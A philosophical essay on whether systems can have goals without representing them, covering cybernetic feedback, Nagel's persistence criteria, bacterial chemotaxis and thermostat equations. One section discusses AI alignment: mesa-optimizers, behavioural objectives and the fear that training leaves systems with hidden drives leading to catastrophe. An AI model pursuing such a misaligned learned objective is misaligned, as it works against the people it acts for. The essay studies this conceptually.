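# Goal-directedness without internal representation: feedback, persistence and selection as accounts of purpose

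## What it means to have a goal without representing it

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards some end state, which is its goal. People describe many things as goal-directed, including a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, a heat-seeking missile, the organs that keep the water content of human blood near 90 per cent, and other people. Some of these systems contain something that represents the goal, but others apparently do not. Since the 1940s, philosophers and biologists have argued over whether a system without such a representation can have a goal in any serious sense and, if it can, what the goal consists in.

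A thermostat switches a heater on when the room drops below 20 °C and off again when the room is warm. A bacterium swims towards food. A person walks across a campus to a lecture. Each can start from many different conditions and end up in much the same one, and each gets back on course after a disturbance. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. If the walker finds a gate locked, they go round it. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes how a bacterium constantly drifts slightly off course, partly because of the drag of the water and partly because it steers imperfectly, and recovers for as long as it stays inside the food gradient. A thrown ball deflected by a gust of wind does not return to its original course.

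The thermostat, the bacterium and the walker share a pattern of behaviour, but it is hard to find much else they have in common. The walker has a lecture hall in mind before setting out. McShea and Babcock give a more everyday example of someone who decides to clear the pinecones from a front yard. This person pictures the cleared yard before putting on shoes, and still intends to clear it after stopping for a snack and a text message. The bacterium, they write, gives the impression of seeking food, knowing the way and trying to reach it, though it cannot literally do any of these.

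### Representation and search

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. For example, the walker's belief that the lecture is in the main hall is false if the organisers have moved the lecture. A goal representation stands for the state that the system is to reach, and it need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely credit organisms with "sub-personal" representations, of which the organisms are unaware. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes a simple way in which a goal representation could produce goal-directed behaviour. The system compares the representation with its actual state, then alters the actual state. He says that some animal behaviour works this way, but not all.

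That recipe comes uncomfortably close to describing a thermostat. One reason to deny that the thermostat's dial represents anything is that it cannot be mistaken; it only sets the temperature at which the heater switches off. But the distinction is thin, and someone with a very undemanding notion of representation could say that the dial does represent something.

In internal search, a process inside a system generates options, scores them against a criterion and picks among them, as a satellite navigation device does when it compares routes by travel time. A system can represent a goal without doing any search. The walker may search when standing in front of a campus map on the first day of term, but by the fiftieth lecture the walker probably doesn't, and still knows where the lecture is.

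Behaviour that looks like search can also come from a much simpler process. Spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt by making detours, during which they lose sight of the prey, and they appear to scan the terrain before setting off. Okasha reports experiments that suggest the spider follows a rule of thumb, although an observer would naturally say that it plans. Under this rule, the spider picks its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, which in ordinary terrain leads it to the prey by the most direct route. The machine counterpart is a heuristic network, a trained neural network that produces its outputs by learned rules without internal search, such as an image classifier that passes pixels through a fixed series of layers to produce a label.

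### Goals and functions

A function is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Functions are easy to confuse with goals, and Okasha, drawing on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, uses a stag's antlers to show the difference. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and only processes and behaviours have goals.

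When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are usually practically the same, as with a bird's dance that attracts mates, but they can differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the movement keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant. Wright took this to be the movement's goal, and a steady supply of oxygen to be its function. Okasha thinks that Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, the plankton respond to light, but the benefit that explains this response is something else that varies with light.

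Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw a similar distinction in machine learning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they separate the purpose for which an outside process has optimized a system from the goal, if any, for which the system itself optimizes. In their example, a bottle cap has a function but no goal, because its designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle, while the cap itself does no searching. They treat plants in much the same way, as organisms that run heuristics evolution selected in advance and that are not "trying" to achieve anything. On this point they disagree with Mayr, who regarded the growth of an organism from egg to adult as a model case of a goal-directed process.

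### Nagel's three families of views

In lectures he gave in 1977, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel sorted accounts of goal-directedness into three families, which he called the intentional, program and system-property views.

On the intentional view, the standard case is a person who has a goal in mind and acts to bring it about. The person's present intention causes the behaviour, which removes the old puzzle of how a future state could cause it. Nagel objected that the view is too narrow, because biologists attribute goals to organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, and to subsystems of organisms, and engineers attribute them to machines. Andrew Woodfield, who defended a version of the view, had argued in 1976 that the concept also has a broader form, which covers any process that arises from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Nagel replied that whatever genetic material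 guides a tadpole towards becoming a frog does not resemble a desire in any useful sense. Okasha agrees with Nagel about tadpoles, but he leaves open the broader suspicion behind Woodfield's view, that people model goals in biology on themselves.

In Mayr's program view, an evolved program guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint, and the process stops when it gets there. By a program Mayr chiefly meant instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. Because the program exists before the process starts, it also answers the puzzle of how a future goal could cause a present process. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) says this puzzle persisted because philosophers had no concept of a program.

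Mayr used the same idea to distinguish goals from mere end points. Every process that runs on physical law alone eventually ends, as a rainstorm does, but its end is not a goal. He called such processes "teleomatic" and those guided by a program "teleonomic". On his account, a salmon swimming upstream has a goal and a rock rolling downhill does not, because only the salmon carries instructions that direct its movement.

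Nagel found Mayr's notion of an open program obscure. He also thought Mayr's account too generous, because the knee reflex is as programmed as anything in the body and hardly seems to aim at anything. He doubted that Mayr could consistently exclude "automatic" processes without losing cases he wanted to keep, such as the workings of a clock. His main objection was that nobody sees the program. People watch an animal and judge, reliably in Nagel's opinion, that it is pursuing something, so the basis of the judgement must lie in the behaviour. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed, arguing that we attribute goal-directedness without being able to examine an internal program.

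Okasha's reply is that Nagel has confused what makes a process goal-directed with how an onlooker can tell that it is. This seems right. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, but the composition was still what made it water. Nagel's objection is even weaker for a trained network, since an engineer can read out all its parameters, although being able to read them does not mean being able to find a goal among them. Genetics is a more serious problem for the program view. Genes plainly matter to all the processes that Mayr had in mind, but gene expression often depends on triggers in the environment. Okasha concludes that a genome which reacts so much to its surroundings is at best metaphorically a program.

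Nagel defended the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. He used the regulation of water in the blood as an example. The behaviour of such a system is plastic and persistent, meaning roughly that the system reaches the same result by different routes and compensates for disturbances along the way. This requires neither a mind nor a past. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that defenders of the view think of goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property, which a system could have even if its parts had come together by accident.

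Whether the bacterium has a goal depends on the view. On the intentional view, it has one only if some state inside it is enough like wanting. Mayr listed a bacterium's movement towards oxygen among his examples of goal-directed behaviour because a program guides it. The same movement is goal-directed by Nagel's criteria because of how it proceeds, regardless of what causes it.

### Why the question arises for AI

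Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, came to this problem through the word "trying". Paul Christiano, one of them, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he meant specifically intent alignment, the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Here "you" stands for the AI's principal, whoever it acts for. His usual example of failure is a system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

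A system can try and fail, so researchers need a second notion to cover competence. Capability robustness means that a system stays competent at pursuing its aim in new situations. The two notions divide the ways an AI system might do harm into pursuing the wrong aim and pursuing the right one badly, which presupposes that the system has an aim.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This depends on the algorithm the system runs, so behaviour that serves some end well is not enough to show that the system is an optimizer. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

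A network that relies on heuristics, without search, has no mesa-objective. If trying requires search, such a network never tries to do anything, so it can be neither intent aligned nor intent misaligned. This would be odd if the network competently steered people towards an outcome they did not want. An account of trying that doesn't require search has to explain what trying does require.

One answer relies on behaviour. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, defines intent alignment by a system's behavioral objective, the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. A system is intent aligned if optimal pursuit of that objective would include nothing that humans would judge bad or dangerous, and capability robust if it performs well on the objective even outside its training conditions. A network can satisfy both definitions without doing any search. But behavioral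 objectives are very easy to attribute. Hubinger and colleagues had granted in 2019 that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have them, a bottle cap's being to behave like a bottle cap. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a reply to the 2020 definitions, asks what the word "intent" adds and considers tying it to the mesa-objective instead. That would give the word more content but again exclude networks that rely on heuristics rather than search.

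It is also unclear whether search deserves its special place. Hubinger and colleagues rely on it because they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. One standing worry about AI concerns systems that may have no tidy objective. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the fear that current training methods will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives and heuristics, which happen to earn reward in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar conditions. The essay takes this fear seriously but rates the danger lower than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Saying that such a tangle "motivates" a system assumes that heuristics can amount to something like a goal.

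The first question is what must be true of a system, or of its history, for it to have a goal without representing it or searching for ways to reach it. The second is whether such a goal is enough for intent.

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that negative feedback is enough for goal-directedness. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a change that shrinks the gap. Gerd Sommerhoff, and later Nagel, explained goal-directedness by the persistence and plasticity of a system's behaviour. Selected-effect theorists identify a trait's purpose with the past effects for which selection preserved it. Theorists of biological organisation attribute purpose to systems that produce and preserve the conditions of their own existence. McShea and Babcock hold that direction comes from a larger field surrounding the thing that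 moves, as a food gradient surrounds a bacterium. Okasha thinks the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes share is an inner representation of the goal, which would rule out goals without representation. If that fails too, he suspects, these processes may have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke in observers.

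## Purpose as control by negative feedback

The feedback account of purpose grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project was unsuccessful but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Engineers had long used negative feedback in steam-engine governors and domestic thermostats. Wiener and Bigelow, working with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, claimed that the same analysis applies to animals and people. Their claim became a founding idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

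### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input, which is any outside event that changes the object. They deliberately leave out what the object is made of and how it works inside. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it by a series of divisions.

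They first distinguish active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A thrown object behaves passively. So does a soaring bird, because the energy that carries it stays in the surrounding air.

Active behaviour is either random or purposeful. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Rosenblueth and his co-authors admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think voluntary action shows that the concept is needed. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses a purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. They suggest that physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to reproduce voluntary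 action because the electrode triggered the output without triggering a purpose.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the common view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to produce random results. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism directs it towards the target.

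Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. They mean negative feedback, in which the object's margin of error relative to the goal controls what it does next. Positive feedback instead strengthens a signal, as when an amplifier returns some of its output to its input. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

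Lastly, behaviour with feedback can be predictive or not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting where it will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can judge only distance from smell, by the strength of the scent. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach.

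Feedback can also go wrong. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot badly, correct even harder, and overshoot further on the other side, until its swings grow so wide that it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, have a similar problem. They seem normal at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests from this similarity that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. It classified machines and organisms together in the hope of results like this.

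The classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, which conflicts with their claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. For example, a frog strikes at a fly so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to correct the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the fly starts the frog's strike, whereas signals from the target guide a torpedo all the way.

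This helps with the frog, but not with another of their examples, a light-insensitive machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object. No signal from the object reaches the machine. Whoever aimed it may have seen the object, but someone who aims a gun may also have seen the target, and they had just denied that a gun is intrinsically purposeful.

They are clearer about what they reject, which is the idea of a future cause that had given teleology a bad name. But they also say that purpose is "quite independent of causality", which is strange because an echo causes the torpedo's rudder to move. Nahas thinks they most likely mean that cause belongs to the study of an object's internal workings and purpose to the study of its outward behaviour, so a purpose cannot compete with a cause. The mechanism offers a simpler answer to the old puzzle about future causes, since the error that moves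 the rudder is a present error.

### A thermostat in numbers

Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius and Ta the temperature outside. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between them, and a heater warms it at a rate of u degrees per hour:

dT/dt = −k(T − Ta) + u

Take k = 0.1 per hour, an outside temperature of 0 and a set point of 20. With the heater off, a room at 20 degrees starts to cool at 2 degrees per hour and eventually reaches 0.

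Many wall thermostats just switch the heater on and off, but a heater with variable output is easier to analyse. In proportional control, the output is proportional to the present error, say u = 0.9(20 − T). The room settles where heating equals heat loss, so 0.9(20 − T) = 0.1T, which gives T = 18. At that temperature the heater adds 1.8 degrees per hour and the room loses the same amount, so the room stays 2 degrees below the target. It can't settle at 20 because the heater would be off and the room would cool.

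If the outside temperature falls to −10, the room settles at 17. Without control it would have cooled by 10 degrees, so the controller cancels nine tenths of the disturbance. A stronger response keeps the room closer to its target. Replacing 0.9 with 9.9 brings the room to 19.8 when it is 0 outside. But real sensors and heaters have delays, and a strong correction that arrives late can cause growing swings like those of the patient's hand.

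Integral control removes the shortfall by letting u accumulate the error over time:

du/dt = c(20 − T), where c is a positive constant

u rises while the room is below 20 and falls while it is above. It can stay constant only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at exactly 20. With 0 outside, u ends at 2 degrees per hour. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the room cools for a time, the accumulated error raises u, and the room returns to 20 with u = 3. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but its stored value now varies with the weather, and control theorists disagree about whether that makes the value a model of the weather. Integral control can be sluggish or unsteady by itself. With these numbers, any c above 0.0025 makes the temperature swing around 20 before it settles, which is one reason engineers often combine the two methods.

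The example is also a problem for a purely behavioural definition of a goal. If the goal is the final condition that the object reaches, the proportional thermostat has a goal of 18 on a mild day and 17 on a cold one. Anyone who can see the dial would say that the goal is 20 and that the thermostat falls short of it. An observer who may not look inside could still work out the 20 by varying the weather and the heat loss and fitting an equation to the results, but this takes much more than observing the final temperature.

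### Integral feedback in a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has an integral controller made of proteins. The cell swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a more or less random direction. It cannot steer directly towards food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant has risen over the last few seconds. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and on average the cell drifts towards higher concentrations.

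Receptors on the cell surface control an enzyme called CheA, which promotes tumbling through a chain of reactions that ends at the motors. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less often. Without other regulation, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and could not respond to a further rise in attractant. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and CheB removes them. After a rise in aspartate, the receptors gain methyl groups until tumbling returns to its earlier rate, which biologists call exact adaptation.

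Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks*, explained how adaptation could be exact without finely tuned amounts of each protein. In a simplified version of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA, where A is the activity. The level of methylation m then obeys:

dm/dt = r − bA

Methylation stops changing only when A = r/b, a value that does not depend on the concentration of aspartate. Yi and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis Through Integral Feedback Control*, showed that this is integral control. Methylation accumulates the difference between the actual activity and r/b, just as u accumulated the temperature error. The set point is just the activity at which two reactions balance. The bacterium has no dial for setting it, and no molecule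 carries the value r/b as a signal.

Alon and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested the idea in living cells by changing the amounts of the proteins. They raised CheR up to about fifty times its normal level and compared the rate of tumbling before a large dose of aspartate with the rate after the cells had adapted. The two rates stayed nearly equal at each level of CheR, even though the steady rate of tumbling and the time the cells took to adapt changed a lot between levels. The model predicts this because more CheR raises r/b but does not bring aspartate into the formula. The cells adapt less precisely to serine, another attractant.

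This loop returns an enzyme's activity to its set point, which isn't quite the same as making the bacterium seek food. The activity is at its set point when the cell sits in a uniform broth and makes no progress, and the cell climbs a gradient only while the activity is off its set point. The loop restores the cell's sensitivity so that it can respond to the next change. It doesn't measure the distance to the food, and it has no target concentration of food. If a goal is whatever a feedback loop holds steady, this loop's goal is a certain level of enzyme activity, and the account still has to explain the search for food.

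### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat with its heater wired backwards would heat a room that was already too hot. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine called the homeostat that could recover from this kind of fault. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates it to 1947 and describes it as four interconnected units that together resisted outside disturbances.

Each unit had a pivoted magnet whose position governed the current it sent to the other units. While the magnets stayed near the centre, the connections stayed as they were. When a magnet swung past a fixed limit, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings and kept stepping until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 390,625 combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection, so that a current that had pushed a magnet back to the centre now drove it further away. The switches would then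 step until they happened on a combination that held the magnets steady again.

Asaro writes that the homeostat embodied a model of goal-directed search that later became central to artificial intelligence. The homeostat is a borderline case of internal search. It produces options and keeps one that meets a criterion, but it doesn't score them beforehand. It puts each setting into effect and drops it if a magnet swings too far. Unlike a thermostat, it can therefore replace the rule that links error to output, and it does so without anything resembling a plan. However, Ashby chose the limits on the magnets, and the machine could not change them.

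### Powers on the control of perception

William Powers, an American control theorist, thought that cybernetics had misdescribed what a feedback system controls. A thermostat keeps the temperature at its sensor steady, while the heater's output, which people say it controls, goes up and down with the weather. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the reading stays high while the rest of the room goes cold. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) concludes that control systems control what they sense, and that their actions vary as much as they must to keep it near some value.

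Powers blamed part of the confusion on a diagram in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Psychologists took the arrow labelled "input" for a sensory stimulus, but it represents the reference signal, the value that the sensed quantity has to match. Engineers draw it as an input because a person sets it from outside, as with the dial of a thermostat. Powers held that an organism's reference signal comes from inside it, and that another name for this signal is purpose. He gave the example of a helmsman who knows that magnetic north lies to the west of true north and so keeps the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course. An experimenter who assumed that the helmsman was trying to match the compass to the intended course would record a constant error where the helmsman sees none.

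Powers made this quantitative with two equations. One gives the output as a function of the input, and the other gives the input as the sum of the effects of the output and the disturbance. He multiplied the change in output per unit of input by the change in input per unit of output to get the loop gain, which is negative in negative feedback. In the proportional thermostat, each degree of error adds 0.9 degrees per hour of heat, which would eventually raise the room's temperature by 9 degrees, so the loop gain is −9 and the thermostat cancels 9/10 of a disturbance. In Powers's experiments, a person used a control stick to keep a bar of light in place on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. The loop gain was typically −30 or stronger, which cancels about 97 per cent of the disturbance.

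Plotting an animal's response against a stimulus, a common method in psychology, can therefore mislead. Consider a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. If the bird tracks well, the bug's image hardly moves on the retina, so there is little image movement to cause the turn, even though the bug appears to cause it that way. The head follows the bug closely because it has to cancel the bug's effect on the image, and that effect depends on optics. Someone who plots head angle against bug position therefore learns about geometry and almost nothing about the bird. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the example of a heated house, where the room temperature barely changes while the heating bill varies widely, and no function links the two.

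The approach also predicts how animals will work for food. If a rat has to press a lever n times for each pellet and it controls the rate at which pellets arrive, then doubling n should double its rate of pressing. Free pellets should slow the pressing, and should stop it once they arrive at the rate the rat was maintaining. Powers reports that both predictions agree with earlier findings, except on extreme schedules, where the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

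William Powers's theory also suggests a better account of the bacterium. Richard Marken and Powers argued in 1989 that *E. coli* controls the rate at which the sensed concentration changes. The cell tumbles sooner when the rate falls below its reference value and later when the rate is above it. On this view the goal is a rising concentration rather than any particular concentration, which fits the way the cell keeps moving up the gradient. Theorists infer the reference value from the behaviour, however, and Powers had a test for whether a system really controls a given variable.

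### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the 1943 definitions were far too loose. Under them, he notes, a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones counts as behaving, since it changes with respect to its surroundings. He also objects that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper does not define. In the ordinary sense of the word, two things correlate if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends in some relation to something. His deeper complaint was that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

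Taylor used the example of a compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. But they conceded the compass example, saying that the needle's behaviour is passive but that it seems desirable to regard its motion as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, including that of a weighted roulette wheel.

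Rosenblueth and Wiener had a more effective example of their own, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver. It is hard to name one if the car swerves when the man does. Still, this does not fully answer Taylor, because a designer who wanted the man dead presumably built the automatic car, and the reader supplies that purpose when recognising what the car is doing.

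The compass is the more damaging case, as the equation for the room shows. With no heater, the room obeys dT/dt = −0.1(T − Ta), where Ta is the temperature outside. This has the same form as proportional control with a set point of Ta, so judged by its behaviour alone, an unheated room is a weak controller that "aims" at the temperature outside. If the compass is purposeful, it is difficult to see why the unheated room isn't, and then nearly everything that comes to rest has a purpose.

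*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* offers a better reply than the 1950 one, pointing out that the magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, as the wind determines where a weathervane points. A feedback mechanism's behaviour depends on the relation between the signal it receives and an internal reference value, so the same signal can lead to different behaviour if the reference differs. Someone can turn a thermostat up without changing the weather, but can change where an unaltered needle comes to rest only by changing the field around it. This seems to be the right distinction, but it depends on what is inside the object, which the 1943 method excluded by design.

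An inner reference also raises the question of whose goal it is. Yin calls the thermostat a teleological machine, but he thinks it differs from an organism chiefly because the user sets its reference, whereas an organism's references are its own. Nahas argues that cybernetics lost this difference by modelling organisms on machines whose purposes come from the people who make and use them. He holds that a goal must belong to an agent. A control engineer could correctly answer that a feedback loop works the same way whoever sets its reference, but this doesn't address Nahas's point about ownership.

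### The missing goal-object

In *Thoughts on Teleology*, Israel Scheffler (1959) raised what is now called the problem of the missing goal-object. Under the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to another object or event, and feedback consists of signals from the goal. But animals and people often pursue things that are not there. A cat might crouch at a hole that the mouse left yesterday. No mouse sends signals to the cat, and the cat will never reach any relation to a mouse in that hole. By the definition, the cat has no goal, or at least not the goal of catching a mouse, although it behaves just as it would if the mouse were there. A torpedo fired into an empty sea presents the same problem.

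Defining the cat's goal as the usual result of crouching at mouseholes would explain its present behaviour by other occasions rather than by the feedback on this one. Another answer is to drop the phrase "signals from the goal". Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a hut where the heater is too weak to get above 12. The hut will never be at 20, so no signal comes from a hut at 20. The heater stays on because the sensor's signal differs from the reference already in the device. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, drawing on Powers, says that the goal is neither outside the mechanism nor in the future.

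The thermostat's reference can be just a dial position, but the cat's would have to specify a mouse, or the sight and feel of one, when there is no mouse to sense. It would also have to guide the cat's waiting even if no mouse ever comes. It is then hard to deny that something in the cat stands for a mouse and that the cat can be wrong about whether one is there. So negative feedback can account for the pursuit of absent things, but in cases like the cat's it seems to rely on a goal representation.

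Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The chemical binds to the bacterium's receptors all the way up the gradient, even if there is nothing to eat at the top. The control loop still works, and a complete description of it would not mention food.

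## Purpose as persistence and plasticity of behaviour

Negative feedback is one way to make something return to its course. Some philosophers thought the return mattered more than the mechanism behind it, and they tried to define goal-directedness by the pattern of behaviour. Suppose the noise of passing whales draws a homing torpedo off course, and the torpedo turns back towards its target ship once the whales have gone. It would also have found the ship from a different launching point. On this approach, the torpedo has a goal because of those two facts.

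### From Sommerhoff to Nagel

Gerd Sommerhoff argued in *Analytical Biology* (1950) that a goal-directed system must be flexible, modifying its behaviour in relation to its target in whatever way will attain the goal. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite offered a simpler criterion in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). The system must move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances, a property he called plasticity. An observer can check this by changing the circumstances, without knowing what is inside the system. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Lee and McShea count both men among the first philosophers to take a behavioural approach to the subject.

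Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, treated persistence and plasticity as separate requirements and asked what sort of organisation produces them. For him, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions, and persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that could keep it from the goal.

Nagel's main example was the water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If an animal drinks a lot, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. If it sweats heavily, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The behaviour is plastic because the concentration returns to about 90 per cent from above or below, and persistent because it does so despite further drinking and sweating.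 This regulation has limits, and an animal that goes without water for long enough will die. The description doesn't require any part of the body to represent the 90 per cent figure. Nagel's account relies instead on a change in some parts bringing about a compensating change in others.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also meets both criteria. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it away, it rolls back. Hardly anyone would say that its goal is to be at the bottom. The marble resembles Taylor's compass needle, but it is a worse problem for Nagel than the needle was for Rosenblueth and his colleagues, because it fits Nagel's criteria so exactly. He admitted that the criteria fit "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

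One could accept the marble as goal-directed, but Nagel thought that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, adds that such a concept would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. If a disease made an animal's body keep the water in its blood at 85 per cent, the body might do so just as persistently as a healthy body maintains the normal level, and 85 per cent would then count as its goal.

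Bedau also rejects the proposal that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in where it ends up. There are probably species that nobody will ever discover, and their members pursue goals that interest no human. Someone may also care very much whether a marble gets back to the bottom of a bowl, but that doesn't give the marble a goal.

Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to require also that the variables governing the system be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this test because its position on the side of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. The rate at which the kidneys work also depends on the concentration of the blood, but only because the body connects the two. No general law of nature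 would prevent a different rate at the same concentration.

Bedau points out that Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent, and tests several versions of the requirement. The simplest is that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes the marble but admits a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, because the local temperature changes the band's length and does not depend on gravity. Temperature has a similar effect on most real pendulums. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum and admits the blood, but it also admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly to the blood's concentration and are not coordinated.

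A different version requires the disturbance to be independent of the correction. This excludes all the pendulums, but also every regulator that works, since a good regulator makes its correction depend on the disturbance. After Woodfield criticised him on this point, Nagel replied that dependence created by the system itself should not count. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread further apart as a steam engine turns faster, reducing the steam supply. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the connection comes from how the machine is built, not from a law of nature.

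Bedau answers that a bowl can be dismantled too. If someone smashes it, displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force. In the intact bowl, then, the system's structure made the force depend on the displacement, so the marble passes the test after all.

This answer seems too quick. The governor's arms are a separate part with a state of their own, so they still have some spread after someone disconnects the governor. The marble's restoring force was only its own weight acting on the slope of the bowl, so no such force is left to vary once someone smashes the bowl. Nagel could therefore require that the correction come from a separate part whose state changes with the displacement but could have been different.

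Bedau uses an elaborate pendulum as a counterexample to the related idea that goal-directed systems need complex and indirect causal connections. The pendulum hangs from a balloon by a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the band. Bedau is right that these complications give the pendulum no goal, but neither the waterfall nor the traffic responds to the position of the bob. If a sensor measured the bob's position and adjusted the magnet to bring it back, the device would be a controller, and it would be much less obvious that it had no goal. So the independence requirement can probably exclude the marble, but only in a form that comes close to negative feedback and that nobody can check from the marble's path alone.

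Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour benefits nothing. He imagines an animal with a balance organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The organ obeys the same physics as the original marble, but its behaviour benefits the animal, and it is part of a goal-directed system. He distinguishes benefiting something from merely sustaining it. Water sustains both a plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it is good only for the plant, because the whirlpool has no interests. Bedau admits that explaining this would require a theory of value.

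Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. Even this weaker claim has difficulty with *E. coli* climbing a gradient of a chemical it cannot eat, because the climb does the bacterium no good. Bedau could reply that climbing gradients usually benefits bacteria, but then the goal of this climb depends on what happens on other occasions.

### Impossible goals

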